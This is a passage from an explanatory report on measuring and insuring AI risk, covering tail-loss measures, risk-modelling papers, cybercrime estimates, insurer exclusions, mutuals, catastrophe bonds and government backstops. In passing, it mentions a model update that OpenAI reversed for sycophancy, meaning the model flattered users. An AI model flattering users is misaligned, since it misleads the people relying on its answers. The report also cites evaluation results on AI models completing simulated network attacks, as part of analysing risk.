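Here the annual loss has probability *u* of being at or below *L*(*u*). If we count only the largest event in each year, the tail average for the five events in the table is about $1.44 billion.

The choice of measure can completely change which risk seems worst. Consider three risks:

| Risk | Expected loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Average over worst 0.5% |
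|---|---|---|---|
| A: a certain loss of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| B: a 1% chance of losing $900 million | $9 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| C: a 0.01% chance of losing $80 billion | $8 million | $0 | $1.6 billion |
| **Order, worst first** | **A, B, C** | **B, A, C** | **C, B, A** |

Over 200,000 hypothetical years, risk A causes a $10 million loss every year, B causes a $900 million loss in about 2,000 of those years, and C causes an $80 billion loss in about 20. Expected loss is each total divided by 200,000, so it is slightly higher for A than for B or C, and it doesn't show how large the losses are in the bad years.

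To find the 1-in-200-year loss, an analyst sorts the years from worst to best and takes the loss from the 1,000th. B has 2,000 bad years, so its 1,000th-worst year is one of them. C has only 20 bad years, so its 1,000th-worst year has no loss, and that would be true even if C's loss were $80 trillion.

The tail average is the mean loss over the first 1,000 years. Each of those years costs $900 million in B, so its tail average is also $900 million. In C, 20 of the years cost $80 billion each and the other 980 cost nothing, which averages $1.6 billion.

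When an organisation adds risks together, the 1-in-200-year loss for the total can also be larger than the sum of the separate 1-in-200-year losses. Sixty independent copies of C would each have a 1-in-200-year loss of zero, but there is a 0.6% chance that at least one of them happens, so the 1-in-200-year loss for all sixty is $80 billion. A company that used this measure to check its projects one at a time would miss that loss. Tail averages don't have this fault, because the tail average of a total is never more than the sum of the separate tail averages.

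But the tail average depends on how much of the tail the analyst includes. Over the worst 1% of years, B averages $900 million and C $800 million, so B ranks first again. Over all years, the tail average equals the expected loss. The tail average also relies on the least certain numbers. If the true probability of C were 0.001%, its tail average would be $160 million, well below B's. With a tail exponent of 1 or below, the tail average is infinite unless losses are capped.

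Which ranking to use depends on who bears the loss. A company worth $1 billion might survive B but not C. A large government could absorb either loss, and might reasonably start with A.

### Attempts to list the events for AI

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods to AI, mostly since 2025. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews practice in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries rule out some unacceptable events by design and estimate probabilities for the rest. Developers of advanced AI can't easily rule out events by design, because a model's internal logic comes from training rather than from code that they write.

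Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to write scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to the resulting harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. Developers would get the probabilities by combining structured surveys of experts with simulations and methods that track how one step depends on another. The paper reviews methods and doesn't estimate losses. Its main criticism of current practice is that developers mostly publish tests of what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test is closer to a wind speed than to a loss, because it doesn't show who would attack, whom they would attack or how large the losses would be.

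*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from a technique developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants, in which engineers combine the failure rates of parts. If a reactor has two independent backup pumps and each fails 1% of the time when needed, both fail 0.01% of the time. The paper explains that this technique doesn't carry over to modern AI, because nobody can break a model into components with known failure rates. Independence is also doubtful, since a model that checks another's work may miss the same errors.

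Their alternative is a workbook in which assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place every risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, using test results where these exist and documented judgement where they don't. The workbook combines the bands into a report card. Each band is an order of magnitude wide, which avoids false precision but allows a wide range of expected losses. A risk with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a loss between $1 billion and $10 billion, has an expected loss anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million.

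Both approaches need a list of events, and compiling one may be the hardest part for AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. They propose that teams of writers produce detailed scenarios to move events out of the last group, and that insurance underwriters then assign each scenario a probability and a loss.

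Terrorism insurance has a precedent for this. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues model the process mathematically but give no probabilities for actual AI catastrophes.

They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, and a 1982 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggests why. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Someone who has just written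 a vivid story about an AI disaster is probably a poor judge of how likely it is.

### Two estimates for cybercrime

Cybercrime is the area where researchers have gone furthest towards actual numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. For each, they multiplied four quantities:

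expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues took the figures for a world without useful AI from published data on cyberattacks, and one expert checked them for each risk model. To estimate how AI would change these figures, they asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests. Nine security specialists did this for ransomware attacks on small businesses, giving ranges as well as best guesses. The work was slow because each specialist had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

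In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses. Murray and colleagues suspect that the apparent fall in the other two is partly because Claude gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data. This removed some of the largest possible values, which lowered the mean. They advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

Each of these models also produces a spread of values, which shows how unsure the experts are about the average. The spread looks like an exceedance curve, but it doesn't show how losses vary from year to year. Even if the experts all agreed that the five events in the table cost $20 million a year on average, a $4 billion year would still be possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that their method doesn't model it separately, and that decision-makers might prefer to know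 the chance of exceeding a given amount.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each if anyone could use it. The estimated increases add up to a single figure of $67.9 billion a year.

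Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves. They also assumed that AI would not help defenders. If it cancelled half of the added harm from simpler crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Their most robust result is that the added harm from public access would far exceed the $1 billion they use as a reference. It would be nearly $14 billion even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year.

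For a reader worried about catastrophes, how the total is divided is more informative than its size. About 73% comes from common crimes by less skilled attackers, and less than 1% from the most sophisticated attacks. The figures for those rare attacks also look odd. Taken literally, the baseline table has six disruptions of critical infrastructure a year, at $3 billion each, and more than one national-scale attack a year, at $10 billion each. The dataset that Henderson and colleagues cited in their study of cyber insurance had only 24 catastrophic cyber events in 30 years. Anterola and colleagues adjusted the rows to add up to $500 billion, so the total is not evidence that any single row is accurate.

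### The Lloyd's cyber scenario

The nearest precedent for an economy-wide AI scenario comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. Lloyd's (2023) published their estimate of the losses if a cyberattack disrupted a major payments system that businesses around the world rely on. The attack needn't involve AI, but like a fault in a widely used model, it would affect many businesses at once. The losses are reductions in world output over five years, and insurers wouldn't cover most of them.

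| Severity | Five-year loss | Stated probability | Stated return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion to $10 trillion | 0.50% | 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1,000 years |

Lloyd's announcement doesn't give the severe loss, but the other figures imply it. If an attack happens, the average of the three losses, weighted by their probabilities, is $3.5 trillion. The expected loss, which also accounts for the chance that no attack happens, is $140 billion.

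The last two columns of the table are inconsistent. Lloyd's defines the percentages as probabilities over five years, but 3.32% over five years is about once in 150 years, and the table lists once in 30. The return periods fit only if the percentages are annual. Lloyd's *Research methodology* also calls the expected loss an "average annual loss". The scenario therefore costs an average of either $28 billion or $140 billion a year, depending on which reading is right. Anyone who saw only the headline figure of $3.5 trillion would miss the mistake.

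Insurers don't seem to have catastrophe models for AI yet. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues urged risk-modelling firms, universities and regulators to start developing AI catastrophe scenarios with estimates of the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so better models would help his business.

Their report does suggest what the events might be. Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents use, so an outage at one of them would be an obvious example. Others include a security hole in software that nearly all agents share, a chain reaction among agents from different companies, and a court ruling that makes many AI users liable at once. The ruling would be easy to overlook in a list of technical failures, since every system could still be working normally.

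### Where AI differs from hurricanes

Any exceedance curve leaves out events its makers didn't think of, even when it covers natural disasters. The earthquake that killed 185 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 came from a fault that geologists had not mapped. They already knew what earthquakes were and how they damage buildings, but the first catastrophic AI failure may be of a kind nobody has described.

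Adding risk C to the five events in the earlier table would raise the average annual loss from $20 million to $28 million, and the average over the worst 0.5% of years from $1.44 billion to about $3 billion. The 1-in-200-year loss would stay at $800 million, so a company that watched only that figure would not notice that risk C was missing.

The events on the list also have to be separate, or the same disaster counts twice. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues can't simply serve as an event table, because its risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count both as a "dangerous capability" and as a weapons risk. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all described the same disaster, that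 chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability.

A second difficulty is that AI failures have no equivalent of wind speed. Engineers can measure wind, test a roof in a wind tunnel and predict the damage fairly well. AI researchers use test scores instead, and experts have to guess how a score translates into losses. Some developers have tried to define more practical units. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack, while Meta refers to security holes that would take human experts a month or more to find. These are closer to a physical measure, but they apply only to hacking, and nobody has proposed a comparable unit for bad medical advice.

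AI models also change much faster than hurricanes do. An estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss covers only the coming year, but it has to account for the systems that people will use in that year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed none of ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed three of ten, and in a later evaluation it completed six of ten. One of the two tests that Murray and colleagues relied on became outdated just as quickly. The best result they used was 55%, from late 2025, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected the test as too easy because leading models scored about 93%.

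When modellers have no loss data for a risk, they can use the loss distribution of a similar one. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases are the only available guide to correlated AI losses. Perrier suggests starting with the known failures of ordinary automation and adding a small probability of something far worse. That probability is still a guess, and the expected loss can depend heavily on it. If the extreme failure costs $50 million, a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds $5,000 to the expected loss, while 1 in 1,000 adds $50,000.

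Finally, the experts who supply the guesses disagree widely. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, the human specialists and Claude gave similar probabilities of success, but the specialists expected much larger increases in the number of attackers and the damage. In some cases, the specialists' and Claude's estimates of the total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The specialists also disagreed with one another most about the more capable AI systems, where a forecast would be most useful.

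### Why a rough curve may still be worth drawing

These problems don't favour a single expected-loss figure, because that figure depends on the same events, probabilities and guesses. An average only makes them harder to see. An analyst who is unsure how often the worst event in the five-event table happens can at least show what difference it makes:

| Assumed frequency of the $4 billion event | Average annual loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Average over worst 0.5% |
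|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 years | $16.4 million | $800 million | $0.86 billion |
| Once in 1,000 years | $20 million | $800 million | $1.44 billion |
| Once in 100 years | $56 million | $4 billion | $4 billion |

The rate varies by a factor of 100 across the rows, and nobody could defend choosing one row over another without more evidence. But in every row, a 1-in-200-year loss is at least $800 million. A board that had seen only "$20 million a year" would not know that. The table can also help the analyst decide what evidence to gather, since halving the uncertainty about outages would barely change any of these figures.

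Murray and colleagues make a related argument for publishing numbers they don't fully trust. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may not realise that they disagree. If they give numbers, and one expects twice as many attackers while the other expects twenty times as many, they can see the disagreement and debate it.

A curve looks more scientific than a guess, and readers may forget the warnings that come with it. Even specialists can publish figures that don't agree, as the confusion over Lloyd's return periods shows. It would help to list the omitted events on the curve itself, along with the range that experts gave for each rate. A company could also refuse to rely on any conclusion that changes when one uncertain rate moves by a factor of ten.

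The history of nuclear insurance is some evidence that modellers can do well with few past accidents. Trout and colleagues report that insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, and give much of the credit to the insurers' own engineers, who inspected the plants. But those engineers had the advantage that a reactor changed little from one year to the next.

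## How insurers charge for uncertainty and where they refuse cover

Insurers use an exceedance curve to set a price. The price has to cover more than the expected loss, because the insurer also needs to hold capital for years much worse than average, and holding it costs money even when nobody claims. For some AI risks this cost is so high that insurers set low limits or refuse cover.

### From expected loss to premium

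A premium covers the expected loss, which is the cost of claims in an average year, and expenses such as salaries and commissions. It also includes a risk load, which compensates the insurer's owners for keeping capital in the company to pay claims in bad years. Solvency rules typically require enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, as Trout and colleagues note in their report on insuring AI agents.

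Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 companies from the earlier example. It holds enough capital to absorb the gap between the expected loss and the 1-in-200-year loss, and its owners want a 10% annual return on that capital.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital above expected loss | $9 million | $990 million |
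| Risk load (10% of capital) | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Premium before expenses | $10.9 million | $109 million |

The insurer needs $10,900 from each company if failures are independent and $109,000 if they share a fault, although each company's expected loss is $10,000 either way.

A company without insurance could keep its own reserve of $990,000. At 10% a year, the reserve would cost $99,000 on top of the $10,000 expected loss, or $109,000 in total. Insurance saves each company about $98,000 a year if failures are independent, because the same $9 million in capital protects all 1,000 companies. If the companies share a fault, insurance saves them nothing, because they all need the money at once. In that case, after the insurer adds its expenses, any company that can raise $1 million would do better to keep its own reserve.

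The 1-in-200-year rule can also make cover far too cheap. If the shared fault had an annual chance of 0.4% instead of 1%, the 1-in-200-year loss would be zero and the insurer would add no risk load. It would charge $4 million for a risk that bankrupts it once in 250 years on average. If it instead set its capital by its average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, $800 million, the premium would be about $84 million.

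The risk load also depends on what else the insurer covers. Suppose its other business requires $5 billion in capital, and losses on that business follow a bell curve and are unrelated to AI. The shared fault is unlikely to coincide with a very bad year in the other business, so covering it raises the required capital by only about $10 million, and the premium before expenses falls to roughly $11 million. This is why large reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can take on risks that would ruin a specialist. But the saving disappears if the same AI failure also produces claims under the insurer's other policies.

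Trout and colleagues propose pricing insurance for AI agents by multiplying the probability of an incident by its severity and by how much the customer uses AI. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and divides by one minus the profit margin. In the 1,000-company example, the accumulation factor would be 1.09 for independent failures and 10.9 for a shared fault. Trout and colleagues consider the accumulation factor the most uncertain part of the price. They think accumulation risk from AI is low or manageable for now, but expect that to change quickly.

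### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge new risks by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In their May 2026 study of the AI insurance market, Leung and colleagues condensed these into six. The table compares their verdicts on two risks:

| Criterion | A company's AI invents false information | A widely shared model fails |
|---|---|---|
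| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers can estimate probability and size | Yes | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Yes | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | No |
| Customers can afford the premium | Yes | No |
| Customers don't cause the loss deliberately | Yes | Yes |

A shared model fails the independence test because every customer that uses it may claim at the same time. Even if an insurer caps each claim, the total loss has no clear limit because the number of users keeps growing. The premium is unaffordable because it has to cover the cost of holding enough capital to pay nearly all the claims at once, as in the $109,000 example.

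Insurers cover hurricanes, even though a single hurricane can damage thousands of houses at once. Leung and colleagues argue that hurricanes, unlike a change in a model's behaviour, are measurable and come from outside. A global insurer can also balance its hurricane risk in Florida against its earthquake risk in Japan, but the same AI model may serve customers in both places.

The second failed test is less clear-cut than the other two, because an insurer can limit its total loss by selling fewer policies, as insurers do in flood-prone areas. But this leaves other companies without cover.

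The verdicts on invented information also look generous. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that an invented refund policy cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while a defamation claim over Google's AI search results seeks $110 million. A risk with that range of losses is hard to price. Companies that use the same model may also get the same false answers, so their claims are not fully independent.

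Allen reports a harsher assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. In October 2025 it judged that generative AI fails three of Berliner's nine original criteria outright, including the limit on the largest possible loss and the requirement that insurers know roughly as much about the risk as their customers do.

### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers used to write most policies without mentioning AI, so they could have to pay for AI losses they had never priced. They call this exposure "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that led to years of disputes over hacking losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

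Insurers began to remove cover for AI-related harm in 2025. The main change came in January 2026, when Verisk's Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms are the basis of many American insurers' policies, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance covers businesses against claims for injury and damage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that one of the new forms, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

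Some insurers wrote their own, broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's wording bars claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a company could lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. By September 2026, more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

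Other insurers now offer explicit AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a performance guarantee that pays if a model's error rate exceeds an agreed level. Testudo began selling policies for AI lawsuits in January 2026, and CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. But Allen reports that specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI, a far larger buyer, had reportedly secured at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025.

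Two measures of the market differ widely on how often insurers exclude AI risks. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which produced 1,430 combinations. Insurers had a public position on 461 of these, and 53% of those positions offered cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. Allen describes a grid from the broker Aon, adapted by the Geneva Association, that compares 14 AI risks with eight traditional kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

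The results differ partly because Leung and colleagues included 14 products designed for AI, while Aon looked at ordinary policies. Leung and colleagues also relied on marketing and other public material, so they treat their 53% as an upper limit. Both findings are consistent with insurers moving AI risk out of general policies and into small specialist ones.

Neither kind of policy provides much cover for a shared fault. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the claims that build up across many customers when one model fails. Trout and colleagues report that insurers manage this risk by setting low limits and excluding events such as a large outage at a model provider. A company's AI insurance can therefore pay if its own chatbot makes a mistake, but not if the model behind it fails for everyone.

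Such an exclusion can be hard to apply. If an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the cause could be the provider's model, the customer's instructions to it, or both. Trout and colleagues note that investigators often can't tell without detailed logs, which many companies don't keep.

Kevin Kalinich, who works on AI and other intangible risks at Aon, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million loss at a single company, but not an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The insurers' ability to control the total matters more here than its size. Several insurers can share a $400 million policy, and each knows the most it could pay. When the losses fall across thousands of policies, each policy looks harmless when an insurer sells it, and perhaps nobody has added up what they could cost together.

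By December 2026 the exclusions had been available for almost a year, and Lyons expected new disputes about what they cover. In one of his examples, a faulty AI vision system on a production line could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. A court might then have to decide whether the resulting injuries arose out of AI or out of the product defects.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, according to Allen. They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expected a specialist market to grow as one did for cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature.

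### What a refusal shows

An insurer may exclude a risk because it doesn't know how large the risk is, so an exclusion doesn't prove that the insurer thinks the risk is high. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI. The association warned that most answers reflected opinion rather than data, because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI.

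In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues found that actuaries and underwriters wanted to charge higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain, even if the best estimate was the same.

Part of this extra charge is sensible, because an insurer that misjudges the probability misjudges it for every customer. Suppose the 1,000 companies fail independently, but the insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that their annual failure rate is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 8.2%. The average rate is still 1% and the expected loss is still $10 million. But the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $19 million to about $96 million, and the premium before expenses rises from $10.9 million to about $18.6 million. If an insurer charges much more than this, the excess may reflect only a dislike of ambiguity.

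Insurers may also refuse cover because they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half the companies have an expected loss of $2,000 and the other half $18,000. If the insurer charges everyone $10,000, the careful companies may go without insurance rather than pay five times their expected loss, and the insurer then has to charge the rest at least $18,000.

Other exclusions are bargaining positions. AIG obtained permission to exclude generative AI but told regulators it had no plans to use the exclusion. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", in which customers pay extra to get back the cover they lost, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer with that strategy may think the risk is insurable at a separate price.

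Whether insurers cover a failure is also a poor guide to how common it is. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products covered model drift, in which a model slowly becomes less accurate, but none of these incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may still be common, since slow changes rarely reach incident databases.

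Many of the people who warn about uninsured AI risk also gain from the warnings. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance policies and maintains a safety standard for AI agents. Trout's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes AIUC's standards and audits as a way to steer AI development. Kalinich works for Aon, which earns money by arranging insurance. Allen's paper recommends licensed private inspectors for AI and was paid for by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes them. Their arguments may still be right, but they are not several independent opinions.

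Insurers have sometimes judged risk better than governments. In the early decades of nuclear power, insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A US government safety study estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The chance of at least one such accident by then was about 71% at the insurers' rate and 2.5% at the government's.

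However, one accident is little evidence, and the two figures may describe different events, since an incident can be serious without a meltdown. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, while the insurers' original rate would imply about ten serious incidents over that period. Safety improvements after 1979 may explain some of the difference. The insurers' estimate was closer at the time, but the later record doesn't show that it was right.

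### Why a premium doesn't measure social harm

Even an accurate liability premium reflects only what the customer might legally have to pay. If the judgment-proof company with $50 million in assets buys cover only up to that amount, its premium reflects 1% of the harm it is expected to cause. Harm that never leads to a successful claim adds nothing to the premium.

A premium can also overstate harm to society. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement moved money from the company to authors and publishers. An insurer would have to count the full payment as a loss, but the loss to society might be larger or smaller. Lawyers' fees also raise premiums, even when a court finds that the customer did nothing wrong.

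The growth of AI lawsuits is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Allen cites a count by Testudo in which the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This growth explains why liability insurers are nervous. But the count includes copyright disputes as well as lawsuits over deaths, and it began when few people used the technology.

### Pools, mutuals and catastrophe bonds

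When a possible loss is too large for one insurer, several arrangements can spread the excess. They differ in who pays, and each gives somebody less reason to prevent the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In a **reinsurance pool**, insurers contribute to a common fund that pays claims above an agreed amount. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The government backs the pool if the fund runs out. An insurer that can transfer a risk to the pool has less reason to inspect its customers, and may be tempted to transfer its worst risks.

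A **mutual** is an insurer that its customers own. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes AI mutuals modelled on shipowners' clubs. The first club began in 1855 because ordinary insurers would not cover claims by injured crew and passengers. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. They share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance for claims up to $3.1 billion.

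Afroze would create separate mutual insurers for AI risks in finance, healthcare and human resources. Each would pay the first $50 million of a claim, and all of them would share any amount between $50 million and $500 million. If membership were voluntary, the riskiest companies would be the most eager to join, so it would be compulsory for large users, such as any organisation that uses AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year.

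Mutual insurance still creates some moral hazard, because the other members pay most of the cost of any one member's mistakes. But those members also own the insurer, so they have good reason to set safety rules and expel a reckless member. The US nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, inspects its members' plants.

A mutual is of little use if all its members fail together. If the 1,000 companies in the example formed one and their shared model failed, each would have to pay in $1 million and would receive $1 million back. Separate mutuals for finance and healthcare would not help if both industries used the same model. (Pooling can even make large losses more likely if their uncapped mean is infinite.)

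A **catastrophe bond** moves an insurer's risk to investors. Suppose an insurer sells $200 million of bonds and puts the money in a trust. Each year it pays investors $12 million on top of the interest the trust earns. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the $200 million. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bonds mature. If the annual chance of the disaster is 2%, the expected payout is $4 million a year, so the other $8 million is effectively a risk load.

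These bonds are expensive because the trust must hold a dollar for every dollar of cover, while a reinsurer can use the same capital to back several unrelated risks. Trout and colleagues estimate that the bonds make up about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Investors would also need to understand the risk, but AI companies know far more about it than investors do.

The biggest obstacle to AI catastrophe bonds may be defining the disaster that triggers payment. If a bond paid out whenever a major provider withdrew a model, OpenAI's reversal of its sycophantic update would have triggered a payment even though few businesses lost much, while a model that gave bad medical summaries unnoticed for a year would not. Leung and colleagues think these bonds have not appeared because nobody has found a trigger that matches insured losses well enough.

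A fixed trigger creates little moral hazard, because the insurer receives the same amount however large its claims are and so still gains from keeping them small. If the payout depended on actual claims, the insurer would have less reason to dispute inflated ones. Moral hazard would be a problem if a model provider bought a fixed-trigger bond itself, because the provider could influence when the trigger occurred.

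### State backstops

A government can promise to pay losses above a certain amount without setting capital aside, because it can borrow or raise taxes afterwards. For example, insurers could cover the first $200 million of losses from the shared fault, and the government could cover the other $800 million.

| | Insurers alone | Insurers with a backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' expected loss | $10 million | $2 million |
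| Risk load | $99 million | $19.8 million |
| Government's expected loss | None | $8 million |
| Total | $109 million | $29.8 million |

Part of the $79.2 million a year that the backstop seems to save was payment for bearing risk, and taxpayers now bear the same risk without payment. The backstop also creates moral hazard, because a safeguard that halved the chance of the fault would prevent $5 million a year in expected losses but lower the insurers' expected loss by only $1 million.

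The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a backstop for nuclear power in the United States after private insurers refused to cover reactors fully. Trout and colleagues describe the three layers it now has. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident. Reactor owners, including those not involved in the accident, then contribute up to about $13 billion between them. Above that, the law limits the industry's liability and leaves further compensation to the government.

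The second layer gives reactor owners a financial reason to worry about one another's safety. The limit above it weakens that incentive, because it in effect makes even rich companies judgment-proof for any damage beyond it. The government has so far made a small profit from the scheme, but there has been no huge accident in that time, so the average is little guide to what one would cost.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers suddenly started to exclude terrorism, but many bank loans required borrowers to have that cover. The exclusions stalled construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

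Under current rules, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. If the Treasury certifies an attack and total insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance involved. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $1 billion in claims would pay $360 million, and the government would pay the other $640 million.

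Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can recover some of its costs through later charges on policies. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, still considers it a helpful model for cyber insurance. The program is due to expire in 2027, and FDD wants Congress to add a separate cyber backstop when renewing it.

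### Proposals from 2026

In a paper published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in September 2026, Allen wants the US government to collect information first. A federal database would gather anonymous reports of ordinary AI failures, and reporting would be compulsory for severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Federal and state officials would also set a date by which insurers must declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar deadline for cyber risk from 2019.

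Allen's third proposal would have states or the federal government license private organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers can see what they are covering. Gabriel Weil, who proposed damages for near misses, objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the financial crisis, when banks could look for the agency most willing to approve their products. Allen replies that the inspectors would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check.

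A federal backstop would come last, once the government had enough data to design it. Allen prefers the Price-Anderson Act's layered model to the terrorism insurance program, because under it the industry would pay before taxpayers. Trout and colleagues have sketched similar layers, in which private insurers would cover about $500 million and an industry fund would provide an amount in the low tens of billions.

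A government backstop can change behaviour before anyone uses it. Companies might rely more heavily on one model, or insurers might check less carefully, because they expect the government to cover the worst losses. Allen is therefore too generous in arguing that the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and it never has to pay.

Trout and colleagues focus more on what insurers can do themselves. They want insurers to price cover for AI agents by testing each system regularly, because claims data will always be out of date. They would exclude failures of shared models from ordinary policies for now and cover them separately, perhaps through a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. They think coordinated work on data, standards and disaster models could raise the cover available to a large company from tens of millions of dollars to billions by 2030.

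Cyber insurance provides mixed evidence for this plan. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers with improving security by asking customers about their safeguards and lowering premiums for good ones. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. According to Allen, they found that insurers competed on price, seldom enforced their security requirements and may have encouraged ransomware by paying ransoms.

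Trout and colleagues answer that some cyber insurers do much better than others. The best quarter pay out a far smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and the paper attributes this gap partly to better checks on customers. But the insurers were sorted by that same share, so the best quarter in any year will include some that were only lucky. The explanation would be more convincing if insurers chosen in advance for having the strictest checks later had fewer claims.

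The US government asks insurers to price an imaginary terrorist attack, and this exercise could be adapted for AI sooner than any of these larger schemes could be introduced. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes running it for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be uncertain, but each insurer would have to add up the policies that a single AI failure could affect.

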